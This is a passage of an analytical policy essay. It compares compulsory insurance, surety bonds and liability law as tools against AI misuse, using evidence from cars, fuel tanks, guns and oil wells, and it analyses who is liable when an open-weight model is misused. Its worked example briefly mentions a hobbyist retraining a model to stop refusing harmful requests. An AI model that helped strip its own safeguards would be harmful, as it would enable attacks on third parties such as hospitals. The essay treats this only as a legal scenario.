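There are two reasons to doubt this figure. First, it seems too large. If the newly insured drivers were 1% of all drivers and had previously caused 1% of road deaths, they would have to cause three times as many once insured. Such drivers may well be riskier than average, but insurance would still have to change their driving enormously. Second, the figure is hard to reconcile with the main result. The method divides the laws' effect on deaths by their effect on uninsured driving. Because the laws reduced uninsured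 driving, they would also have to increase deaths for this method to show that insurance causes deaths. Yet the main estimate was a small fall in deaths. The two calculations must use different years or adjustments, perhaps because the figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976.

Another study of American states, *On the Road Again*, covers 1982 to 2006 and finds higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of cover. This supports Cohen and Dehejia's conclusion, though states that raise their minimums may differ in other ways. Compulsory car insurance does not seem to have made roads measurably safer, and may have made them somewhat more dangerous.

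Cohen and Dehejia's evidence on liability itself is stronger. Sixteen states adopted "no-fault" systems, most of which restrict lawsuits after a crash and leave drivers to claim from their own insurers. Compared with compulsory insurance alone, these systems increased road deaths by about 6%. Requiring insurance while weakening liability can increase deaths, perhaps because an insurer that doesn't have to pay a driver's victims has less reason to charge that driver for endangering them.

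Two differences between drivers and tank owners probably also help explain the results. Careless drivers risk injury as well as lawsuits, so most drivers have some reason to be careful with or without insurance. An insurer can also check a tank's age much more easily than whether a driver is paying attention.

### How people evade mandates

Mandates work best when people must show proof of insurance to get permission for an activity. Cohen and Dehejia found that states which checked insurance when drivers registered their vehicles reduced the uninsured share by a further 1.7 percentage points. Checking after an accident had no significant effect. A driver can still buy a policy, register the car and then stop paying, so 35 states made insurers tell the authorities when a policy lapsed.

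Nearly every state now requires drivers to have insurance, but many still go without it. The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that the uninsured share in 1997 ranged from 4% in Maine to 30% in Colorado and South Carolina, and that the national share in 2023 was about 15%. Some of these drivers have so little money that a lawsuit would cost them less than the premiums.

People who cannot get a licence are especially hard to bring into the insurance system. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) studied the states that began giving licences to immigrants without legal status. The change was associated with a 1% increase in liability cover. Insurance claims also rose, but road deaths did not measurably change. So a state can sometimes get more people insured by making licences easier to get, without adding penalties for people without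 one.

Compulsory insurance is much easier to enforce for fuel tanks than for cars. A tank stays in one place, the state keeps a record of it, and the owner must keep insuring it until the state approves its closure. Officials told Yin and colleagues that nearly every owner had the required cover.

### Gun insurance and intended harm

Gun insurance is a closer parallel to AI misuse, because most gun harm is deliberate. Since January 2023, San José, California, has required gun owners to have a homeowner's, renter's or gun policy that covers accidental use of the weapon (City of San José, 2023). But accidents cause only about 1% of American gun deaths. Nearly all the rest are suicides and homicides, which the required insurance does not have to cover.

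Insurers usually exclude harm that the policyholder intends. An insurer can estimate how many of 10,000 gun owners will have an accident, but someone who plans to shoot another person decides whether the loss happens. People with such plans would also be especially keen to buy cover, which would raise the price for everyone else. The law often supports the exclusion, because cover for deliberate harm would spare offenders some of the consequences of their crimes. Under California's insurance code, for example, insurers are not liable for losses caused by a policyholder's wilful act.

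The exclusion generally depends on what the insured person intended, so a policy can sometimes pay when the policyholder was careless and somebody else committed the crime. Under San José's ordinance, for example, the owner of a stolen gun remains liable until reporting the theft, according to Insurance Journal's *Gun Rights Group Files Suit Against California City’s Liability Insurance Law* (2022). This gives owners a reason to lock up their guns and report thefts quickly, even though no insurer would cover the thief.

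Enforcement of the ordinance looks weak. Owners must keep a form attesting that they have insurance (*Nat’l Ass’n for Gun Rights, Inc. v. City of San Jose*), but the mayor said before the rule took effect that uninsured owners would not lose their guns or face criminal charges. There seems to be no published study of whether the ordinance has reduced shootings. It may not have led many people to buy new insurance, because many homeowners already had a suitable policy.

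Gun insurance mandates also face constitutional challenges in the United States. A federal judge upheld San José's requirement in July 2023. New Jersey required $300,000 of liability cover, but three appeal judges ruled against the requirement in September 2025, according to *Federal Appeals Court Strikes Major Blow to NJ’s Anti-Gun Carry Laws* (2025), an article in the pro-gun outlet AmmoLand. The full appeals court reheard the case in February 2026.

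### Paying victims when nobody is insured

A victim may still get compensation when the wrongdoer has no insurance or has vanished. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by drivers who are uninsured or cannot be traced. Motor insurers fund it and pass the cost on to their customers. In the United States, many drivers instead buy "uninsured motorist" cover, so that their own insurer pays if the driver at fault has no insurance or flees.

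Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau pays for some deliberate harm. In *Gardner v Moore* (1984), the House of Lords held that it had to compensate a man whom an uninsured driver had run down on purpose. The usual objection to insuring intended harm is weaker here because the money goes to the victim and the bureau can still try to recover it from the driver.

A government could set up a similar fund for victims of AI misuse and charge AI companies for it. The fund would help people whose attackers nobody can identify, but it would not deter the attackers, who would pay nothing. It would also do little to make AI companies more careful if they all paid the same rate, as tank owners did under the state funds. Charging a host more when its customers caused more damage would give the host a reason to screen them, but somebody would first have to trace the damage to that host.

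### Where AI fits

Four conditions seem to separate the fuel-tank mandate from the less successful ones. The table compares them with two AI cases: an anonymous person running a downloaded model, and a domestic company that runs models for customers.

| Condition | Fuel tanks | Cars | Guns in San José | Anonymous AI user | Domestic AI host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities can find those who must insure | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful | No | Yes |
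| They can stop people who operate without cover | Yes | Partly | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Insurers can see the precautions that matter | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| The policy covers the main harm | Yes | Yes | No | No | Possibly |

Requiring anonymous users to carry insurance would not work. People who run a downloaded model at home do not register it and never have to show anyone proof of insurance. A government could demand proof when people buy powerful graphics cards, but millions of gamers would then have to buy insurance so that the rule could reach a few criminals. The policies would also do little for victims, because they would normally exclude deliberate attacks.

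The domestic host is a more promising target. A regulator could bar it from operating without insurance and require the insurer to report a lapsed policy, as many states do with cars. The host does not intend its customers' crimes, so an insurer could in principle cover its liability for them. Risk-rated premiums would be harder to set than they were for tanks, because Michigan's insurers already knew that old steel tanks leak, while an AI insurer would have to find out how much each kind of customer check reduces misuse.

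Slow claims would add to the difficulty. Rappaport (2016) examined insurance for American police misconduct, distinguishing types of misconduct by the size of claims and how long victims take to make them. Rappaport concluded that insurers could plausibly take over some regulation of police violence, but not yet of the misconduct that leads to wrongful convictions. Similarly, an insurer might learn quickly from an attack by a customer that shuts down a hospital, but much more slowly from data thefts that victims discover years later.

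Insurance can also encourage the crime it covers. *The Dark Side of Insurance* points out that when cyber insurers pay ransoms, they help hackers fund more attacks. Compulsory AI insurance could do the same if it covered ransoms, but not if it covered only repairs and victims' losses.

Some businesses already insure people against harm by strangers who would be hard to sue. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe how eBay Motors, an online car market, offered to repay buyers up to $50,000 if a seller defrauded them. It charged sellers for this protection and could raise the price for those with bad records or expel them. An AI host could likewise charge more for riskier uses and close the accounts of customers who cause claims. But eBay protects buyers because it wants their business, and the victims of an AI attack are usually not the host's customers. Without liability or a mandate, the host has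 much less reason to pay to protect them.

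## What do compulsory bonds achieve?

A bond, unlike insurance, is meant to leave the loss with the firm. American regulators have long required bonds from companies that drill or mine. An abandoned oil well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater, but its owner has little reason to pay to seal it once the oil has run out.

On federal land, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) must obtain a bond before an oil or gas company disturbs the ground. The company can pledge cash, Treasury securities or similar assets, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from a budget watchdog. If the company plugs the well and restores the site, BLM returns the money. If the company goes bankrupt or walks away, BLM spends the money on the clean-up. Only BLM can claim on the bond. Where somebody other than the federal government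 owns the surface, the company may have to post another bond for damage such as ruined crops.

The company can buy a surety bond instead. Suppose it buys a $150,000 bond, for which the guarantor charges 2%, or $3,000 a year, and then abandons three wells that cost $71,000 each to clean up. BLM collects $150,000 from the guarantor, taxpayers pay the other $63,000, and the guarantor demands its $150,000 back from the company. Because the company owes this money, *What New Mexicos Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, by the insurance broker AssuredPartners, says that a surety bond does not transfer risk, but that is true only while the company can repay. If the company is bankrupt, the guarantor bears the loss, so guarantors may demand collateral from a financially weak company or refuse to issue it a bond.

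| | Cash deposit | Surety bond | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm pays at the start | The full amount | A yearly fee, sometimes with collateral | A yearly premium |
| Who bears a covered loss if the firm is solvent | The firm | The firm, after the guarantor has paid | The insurer, above any deductible |
| Who bears it if the firm is bankrupt | The firm, through its deposit | The guarantor | The insurer |
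| What the seller has to judge | There is no seller | Whether the firm will meet its duties or repay | How likely a loss is, and how large |

### Oil and gas in Texas

The best evidence on what bonds do comes from a 2001 Texas law that made them compulsory for every oil and gas operator. An operator with up to ten wells needs a bond of $25,000, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. That is a lot of money for some of them, since a fifth of the state's operators had yearly revenue below about $27,000.

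In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) compared companies that already had a bond with those that did not yet need one. This comparison was possible because each company had to comply with the state's rule when its yearly licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose their date.

Many small companies left the industry. The table shows the share of operators that left in each year, counted from March, using figures from Boomhower's online appendix.

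| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (bonds phased in) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Departures in 2003 were lower than before the law, so some of the companies that quit in 2002 would probably have left within a few years anyway.

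Oil production fell much less than the number of companies. Output at the smallest 80% of operators dropped by about 5% when they became subject to the rule, and larger companies took over many of the wells. Among the smallest 60% of operators, 15.6% of leases (rights to drill a particular site) changed hands during the phase-in, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. For their most productive leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Boomhower concludes that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and that the production that disappeared was high-cost and may not have been worth the damage it caused.

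The environmental results were large. Before the rule, companies leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month. From March 2003, when departing companies had been through the new requirement, they abandoned about 3 a month. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% after adjusting for the trend in neighbouring Louisiana.

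I find the result for abandoned wells the most convincing of the three, because plugging is what the bond guarantees and the drop came when it should in theory. But part of the drop reflects which companies were left, since the weakest had already gone, some without ever posting a bond. Boomhower counts violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before anyone had to comply. Companies may have been preparing to comply, but the effect of anything else that changed in mid-2001 would look the same. The blowout records also could not be matched reliably to companies, so they do not show whether small operators account for the fall in blowouts.

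Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A $25,000 bond might therefore pay for one well out of ten. The Texas rule seems to have worked more by making each company satisfy a guarantor than by setting money aside. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, says the price of a bond depended on a driller's finances and safety record, so the worst operators would have found one expensive or impossible to get.

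### Bonds that are too small

A bond that screens companies well can still leave the public to pay most of the clean-up cost. In 2023 the US Bureau of Land Management held about $425 million in bonds for 110,000 oil and gas wells, or $3,873 per well, while the average clean-up cost was $71,000. Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that if bonds returned to their 2023 level, they would fall $6.2 billion short of the clean-up costs for wells now producing. The public would owe the full amount only if every operator defaulted, so the likely cost is lower.

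But defaults are common. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025) cites a 2023 count of 141,959 documented orphaned wells, which are wells whose owners cannot be found or cannot pay. The count was 92,203 in 2020, though most of the increase came from better records. Another 250,000 to 740,000 may be undocumented. Congress has provided $4.7 billion, and by June 2025 states had used their share to plug 10,257 wells. Louisiana still gained 1,128 orphaned wells in 2025, mainly because of two bankruptcies, and Ohio gained 921 while sealing 480, according to S&P Global.

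The same agency does far better with mines for gold, copper and other hard-rock minerals. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, found that BLM held more than $3 billion for 1,425 operations, only about $11 million less than it estimated the clean-up would cost. BLM comes this close because each mining company must post the estimated cost of restoring its site, and officials review the estimate every two or three years. For oil wells, GAO found that 82% of bonds were at the legal minimum, which for a single lease had been $10,000 since 1960. A $25,000 bond covered all of a company's wells in a state, however many it had. Inflation and deeper drilling widened the gap between these minimums and the cost of clean-up.

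Site-by-site estimates can also be wrong. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 bonds and similar guarantees between 2007 and 2016, and states reported that the money was enough in about 52% of cases and too little in about 22%, according to Courthouse News. One reason, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), is that some mines turn out to need water treatment for many years, and regulators have trouble getting more money from a company after it has started digging. Some states also accept "self-bonds", in which a coal company guarantees the cost with its own finances, so the guarantee is worth least when the company is failing and the state needs the money.

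Raising bond amounts is politically hard. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) increased the minimum to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and gave operators time to comply. In June 2026, before the increase had taken full effect, it proposed going back to $10,000 and $25,000. BLM's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that high bonds tie up capital and that many small operators could not get them, and says that officials can still demand more from risky companies. In an economic analysis quoted by the campaign group WORC, BLM estimates that lower bonds would save operators $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year and cost the agency and the public $1.3 million to $3.0 million. This supports the case against large bonds, but the estimate does not put a dollar value on pollution from wells that stay unplugged for longer.

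### Bonds for crypto exchanges

The money-transmitter bonds that many US states require of crypto exchanges are also small. They protect customers whose money a company takes and fails to deliver. A model law that state banking regulators published in 2021, and that many states have adopted at least in part, sets the bond between $100,000 and $500,000, depending on how much the company owes customers in that state. Fifty bonds at the maximum would total $25 million. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing, and most of those customers lived outside the United States. There seems to be no public tally of what such bonds have paid after exchange failures, but bonds of this size could have repaid only a small fraction of such a loss. The bonds probably serve mainly to keep out applicants whom no guarantor will back.

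### What people have proposed for AI

Few people seem to have proposed bonds for AI, and most of the proposals are for catastrophe bonds, which work more like insurance. A company or its insurer raises, say, $100 million from investors, and a trustee holds the money. The investors receive interest for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happens before the bond matures, the trustee pays out the money and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back.

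AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover risks too extreme for ordinary insurers and force AI labs to adopt tougher safety standards. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose a version in which investors demand a higher return from developers whose systems behave less predictably. They are concerned with AI that misbehaves on its own rather than with people who misuse it.

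Investors would need some way to estimate the risk, and AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of historical data as the core difficulty. They would also need a clear trigger for payment. An earthquake bond can pay out when the ground shakes hard enough, but a reader commenting on the AI Frontiers proposal pointed out that, for an AI bond, somebody would have to decide which damage counts as caused by AI. For misuse, that means proving which model a criminal used. A developer that has already released its weights could also let the cover lapse when the bond matured, while copies of the weights kept circulating.

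### Who would post, and how much

An ordinary bond, posted by the firm itself, suits oil wells because nearly every well has to be plugged eventually, so a $71,000 deposit covers an equal cost that is almost certain to arise. Serious misuse of a particular AI service is unlikely in any one year but could be very expensive. If each of fifty hosts had a 2% yearly chance of causing a $100 million loss, full deposits would tie up $5 billion to pay for an average of one loss a year. An insurer covering all fifty could hold much less in reserve.

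A deposit can change behaviour without covering the whole loss. It must be at least the yearly cost of a precaution divided by the precaution's reduction in the yearly chance of forfeiture. If customer checks cost a host $20,000 a year and cut that chance from 3% to 1%, the deposit must be at least $1 million. (For the hosting company in the earlier example, whose checks cost $0.5 million, the minimum is $50 million.) If investigators can trace only one attack in five to the host, the $1 million minimum rises to $5 million.

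Such deposits are expensive to hold. If the host could earn five percentage points more by investing the $1 million in its business than it earns on deposit, the deposit would cost it $50,000 a year, two and a half times as much as the checks. A regulator who already knows that the checks work would do better to require them directly.

The deposit can be much smaller if the host forfeits it for breaking a specific duty instead of for causing harm. Suppose a host must close an account within a day of a valid warning from the police. Each year, a careless host has a 50% chance of getting caught missing the deadline, and a host that spends $20,000 on staff has a 5% chance. A deposit of about $45,000 is then enough to make the spending worthwhile. The deposit works as a fine that the government collects in advance, so it can't go unpaid because the host is unable or unwilling to pay. The host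 would have to top up the deposit after each forfeiture to stay in business, and could have it back a year or two after closing, once any outstanding warnings were settled. The deposit would do little to compensate victims, who might have lost millions.

The same arrangement could apply to a deployer that builds a service on somebody else's model and controls the accounts. Like an insurance mandate, it cannot reach an anonymous user at home. A country could require a foreign host to pay the deposit before entering its market.

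### Locking up money after a release

Bonds are harder to apply to developers of open-weight models. A developer could post a bond before release and forfeit it for, say, falsifying the results of a required safety test. Officials could check the results within months and return the money if they were not falsified. But a bond that covers misuse of the model has no natural return date, because people can keep using copies indefinitely.

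If the bond is never returned, it becomes a fee for publishing and doesn't reward a developer for making its model safer, because the developer loses its $10 million whether the model turns out to be harmless or disastrous. Even if the bond is returned after ten years, a developer that did nothing wrong would give up about $5 million at the same five-point difference in returns.

Coal regulation offers a compromise. Part of a mining company's duty to restore land is to show that new vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry areas. A legislature could likewise hold an AI developer's deposit for a fixed period and return it in stages. Two or three years might cover most of the harm that the developer's decision adds, since misusers would probably have moved on to newer open models by then. That is a guess about how quickly models go out of date, and anyone who kept an old model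 could still use it.

A trust may be more suitable than a bond for costs that continue for decades. Pennsylvania uses both to cover the treatment of polluted water from closed mines. In January 2026 its fully funded trusts held $349.2 million against a target of $271.3 million, but seven others had $55.7 million of the $129 million they needed, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Bureau of Mining Programs January 22, 2026 Update* (2026). Nobody can estimate the cost of a model's future misuse as well as Pennsylvania can estimate the cost of treating a known flow of water.

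### Small developers and the guarantor's judgement

A bond requirement for open-weight developers would most burden small companies, universities and non-profits. When small firms left the industry in Texas, the damage was limited because larger companies could take over their good wells. But if a non-profit laboratory decides not to publish a model, usually nobody else can. A developer might also avoid the rule by releasing the weights anonymously or through a company with no assets. Oil companies have similarly avoided plugging wells by transferring them to other firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-earning wells are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer.

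Screening by guarantors would justify some of this cost if they could tell dangerous models from safe ones. But a guarantor mostly needs to know whether it will be repaid, so it may prefer a rich company with a risky model to a university with a harmless one. Guarantors can also abandon a whole industry. M&K Oil, a family firm that drilled its first Wyoming well in 1974, has tried several times to buy a surety bond and failed, and does not know why, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule* (2025).

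Wyoming has responded with a state-backed bonding pool for independent producers (Cowboy State Daily, *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool*, 2026). A pool for small AI developers would similarly lower the barrier, but it would lose much of the screening unless it rejected some applicants or charged them according to risk. It could also run short of money. Virginia's pool for coal mines is underfunded because its fees are too low, according to the Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, and one company's self-bonds account for $190 million of the pool's liability.

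A $45,000 surety bond tied to specific duties would cost a host about $900 a year at a 2% fee, which even a small company could afford if a guarantor would back it. A multimillion-dollar bond on releasing weights would be a much bigger obstacle. It would affect little beyond the choices a developer makes before publication, and a testing rule could address those without locking up any money.

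## Who can be held liable when an open-weight model is misused?

Liability insurance pays out only if the insured company is legally responsible for the harm. When a criminal uses an open-weight model, it is often unclear which company, if any, is responsible. Suppose a company in California publishes the weights of a model that is good at programming. A hobbyist retrains a copy to stop it refusing harmful requests and uploads it to a repository. A small company downloads that version, runs it on servers rented from a cloud provider, and sells access to it as a coding assistant. A customer using a false name then uses the assistant to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital loses $4 million in repair costs and missed income, one patient has a stroke while waiting for a delayed operation, and another loses $20,000 to a fraud based on stolen records.

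### The attacker and the company that sold access

The attacker owes damages to all three victims. American courts let a victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand records that might identify the attacker, such as payment details from the company that sold access. The search fails if the attacker paid in cryptocurrency under a false name. If the attacker had run the model at home, there might be no company to demand records from. The hobbyist who removed the safeguards may be just as hard to find, and is unlikely to be able to pay $4 million.

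The company that sold access is a better target for a lawsuit, because it chose the model, controlled the accounts and could have watched for attacks. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. American law generally requires people to take care in their own activities, though not to protect strangers from other people's crimes, and selling an AI agent without safeguards to anonymous customers is risky.

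The company will probably argue that the attacker's crime, rather than its own carelessness, caused the harm. Such a crime, which lawyers call an intervening cause, often ends the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier, but not when the danger of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its master keys on an unattended desk can't simply blame the thief who uses them, because theft is the reason for guarding the keys. Hacking is likewise an obvious reason to monitor a powerful coding agent.

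Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Courts readily award negligence damages for a physical injury like the stroke, but most American courts are reluctant to award them for purely financial losses to people who had no prior relationship with the defendant. That could defeat the defrauded patient's claim and much of the hospital's. The hospital might argue that the attacker damaged its property by destroying data, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

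Even a plaintiff who wins may recover only part of the loss. Many states make each defendant pay only for its own share of the blame, and some let the jury assign a share to a criminal who is not in court. If a jury put 70% of the blame on the attacker, 15% on the hospital for poor security and 15% on the company, the company would owe $600,000 of the hospital's $4 million loss.

### The cloud provider and the repository

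The cloud provider and the repository probably have more money, but they had less to do with the attack. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered when a company that serves wrongdoers becomes responsible for what they do. A gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and the terrorist group Islamic State claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal law that lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to a terrorist attack. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it.

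The Court unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a wrong. The companies had treated the group much like their billions of other users and had no particular connection with the nightclub attack. The relatives also identified no legal duty to close accounts used for illegal purposes. The Court left open a different result for a supplier that provides its service in an unusual way or sells something exceptionally dangerous.

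A cloud provider that rents the same servers to everyone would rely on this reasoning. Its position would be weaker if the police had warned it about this particular attack and it had kept the servers running.

The repository has further defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else supplied. Whether this protects a site that distributes dangerous model weights is unsettled. In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, if they act quickly once they learn of it. The European rule gives a repository a reason to respond to complaints, but neither rule gives it much reason to look for dangerous models itself.

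### The developer that published the weights

The California developer may be the richest defendant, but it is also the furthest from the crime. Gun makers are in a similar position. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court considered whether Mexico could sue them over violence by drug cartels. A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if the maker knowingly broke a law on gun sales and that violation caused the harm. Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers, failing to supervise those dealers, and designing guns to appeal to cartel members.

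The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, or plausibly alleged that the makers wanted such sales to succeed. The Court considered knowing that some dealers broke the law and doing little about it to be indifference rather than help. The designs that cartel members liked also appealed to many lawful buyers.

These two decisions would make it hard to show that the developer aided and abetted the hospital attack, since it published the same file for everyone and knew nothing about the attacker. But neither settles whether an AI developer can be liable for negligence or for a defective product. The Twitter case was about knowing assistance, and Mexico had to allege a knowing violation only because Congress had shielded gun makers from ordinary claims. Congress has not shielded AI developers in this way, though the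 RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would do so if they disclose how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, sees another difference between guns and AI. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are building safeguards that block harmful uses and allow others. This distinction is persuasive when the developer runs the model itself, but much less so when the weights are published, because anyone can then remove the safeguards, as the hobbyist did.

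A negligence claim would depend on what the developer did before publishing the model. Weil expects such claims to fail under current law if the developer carried out the usual testing and safety training, even if its engineers knew that people could get round the safeguards. Courts usually ask whether someone did something carelessly, and seldom whether they should have done it at all. After a car crash, for instance, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. The decision to publish an open-weight model may matter more than anything else the developer did, yet a court might never examine it.

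Following industry custom is not a complete defence, however. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio, although tugboats commonly went without one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. A court could similarly fault an AI developer for skipping a cheap precaution, such as removing detailed hacking instructions from the training data, even if its competitors did too. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can influence what courts consider reasonable.

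Victims could also use the developer's own safety tests as evidence. If those tests showed that the model could break into networks, the developer would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable. That risk might tempt developers to test less, although a court could treat a failure to test as careless in itself.

Product liability would let victims avoid some of these arguments, because manufacturers can be strictly liable for defective products. But it is unclear whether weights are a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the contents of a book about mushrooms were not a product. Two readers had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it regarded as tools, and suggested that software might be a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed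 against the makers of the chatbot service Character.AI after a teenager's suicide. Published weights are a harder case than an app that a company runs for its customers, because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it.

Victims would also have to show that the model was already defective when the developer published it. Manufacturers generally avoid liability for harm from later alterations they could not have foreseen. People remove the safeguards from open models so often that a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this. But in many states victims must also describe a reasonable safer design. If retraining can strip out any safeguard, the only safer designs may be a less capable model or one whose weights stay private, and a court might regard either as a different product.

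### Proving which model was used

Victims can bring these claims against the developer only if they know whose model was used. The hospital's investigators may recover the malicious code and records of the break-in, but these don't necessarily show which model the attacker used. The company that sold access should be able to tell them which model it was running, if it kept records and is honest. Researchers can sometimes identify a model by sending it test questions, as Zhang and colleagues did with the resellers. But that requires access to the running model, which investigators won't have if the attacker ran it on a home computer they never find.

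In an ordinary civil case, the victim must show that the defendant's product was more likely than not the one involved. If the evidence shows only that three developers' models are equally likely to have been used, the probability for each is one in three, and the claim fails against all three.

American courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, and one of them hit him in the eye. California's highest court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it decades earlier. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, so the court let the victims recover damages from each maker in proportion to its market share.

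Neither solution works well for open models. Both hunters had been careless, but two of the three AI developers may have done nothing wrong. Models also differ in how useful they are for hacking, and it is hard to tell from download counts who uses them for crime.

Even if victims can identify the model, the developer may argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a different one. If courts accept this argument, every developer may escape liability once several comparable models are available, because each can point to the others. If courts reject it, a developer may have to pay for attacks that would have happened without its model.

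### What changes in the EU

Victims in the EU will soon have another option, because member states must adopt a revised product liability law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software, including an AI system, is a product, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

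The directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably be exempt, as would most non-profit organisations. Putting the software in an open repository does not by itself count as commercial supply. But supplying a free product can still be commercial, so a company might be liable if it gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services or demands personal data in return.

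It is also uncertain which open-weight models count as open-source software. According to a comparison of EU laws on Interoperable Europe, an EU website, the AI Act's exemption for open models refers explicitly to weights, while the product liability directive refers to openly shared source code and the freedom to run, change and redistribute the software. A model whose developer publishes the weights but bans some uses might not meet the directive's description. The directive also does not treat information, including "mere source code", as a product, so developers could argue that weights are only information. However, a court may prefer to treat them as part of an AI system, which the directive covers.

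The open-source exclusion does not protect a business that builds a commercial product on a non-commercial model. If the California developer were a university and the small company sold its service in Europe, the company could be liable for a defect in the university's model. This makes the party that controls the accounts responsible, though it may have few assets.

The directive's limits on damages may matter more than its treatment of open source. It compensates only people, not organisations, so the hospital would get nothing. It also excludes purely financial loss, which probably rules out the $20,000 fraud. It would cover the patient's stroke, or the cost of restoring family photographs that an attacker deleted from a home computer. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But the patient would still have to show that the model was defective,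 and it is not obvious that a model is defective when it does what an attacker asks.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given victims easier access to evidence, and courts would sometimes have presumed that a developer's or user's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. The hospital and the defrauded patient would therefore depend on each country's ordinary law.

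### American bills and the White House

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing law would be more effective, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October 2026 the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify consequences for failing to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents establish how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between them and users. Relying on existing law therefore leaves judges to settle the questions about open weights, and they can do so only when a victim has found someone to sue.

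The most detailed proposal in the U.S. Congress to change the law is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. It would define AI systems as products and make developers strictly liable for defective ones that are unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Developers could also be liable for careless design or inadequate warnings.

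The bill never mentions open weights, but it could affect who is liable when they are misused. A developer would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a change that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. Developers know that people remove safeguards from open models, so a court could find that the California company should have anticipated the hobbyist's changes, and the company would then lose this defence. The hobbyist might also escape liability under the bill, because it makes people who modify a model liable only for changes that meet the same definition.

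The bill would also do little to hold the company that sold access responsible. Unless that company had substantially modified or intentionally misused the model, it could ask to be dismissed from the case as long as the developer was present and able to pay. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company would have to take its place. The developer might therefore be left in the case without the company, even though the company could have closed the attacker's account and the developer could not see it.

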